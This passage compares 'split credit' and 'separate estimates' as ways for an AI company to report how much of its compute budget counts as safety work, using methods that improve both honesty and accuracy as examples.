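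**Split credit** avoids the all-or-nothing choice. The company might count half of the report writer's 210 units as safety and half as capabilities, which would put its safety share at 14.5%. The units still add up to 1,000, so nothing is counted twice. However, the even split is arbitrary, and it suggests that the company could stop funding one half and keep the other, which it can't do if the same judgments make the model both more honest and more accurate. Split credit also doesn't show the size of the effects, so a method that greatly improves both safety and capability is recorded the same way as one that barely changes either.

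**Separate estimates** list the cost once, then each effect, such as the debate method's gains in disclosure and in accuracy. This is the most informative record for someone deciding whether to publish, especially if it also compares the method with the best one rivals already have.

Its weakness is that the effects are difficult to measure before a project starts and, for hard-to-verify tasks, even afterward. The company that makes the estimates may choose flattering tests, and its estimate of the capability effect will go out of date as rivals catch up. Points of disclosure and points of accuracy also can't be added together to get a percentage of a budget. A company that has promised a share of its computing power would still have to publish how much it used for each kind of work, including the uses it counted as safety, so that others could recalculate the total under their own definition.
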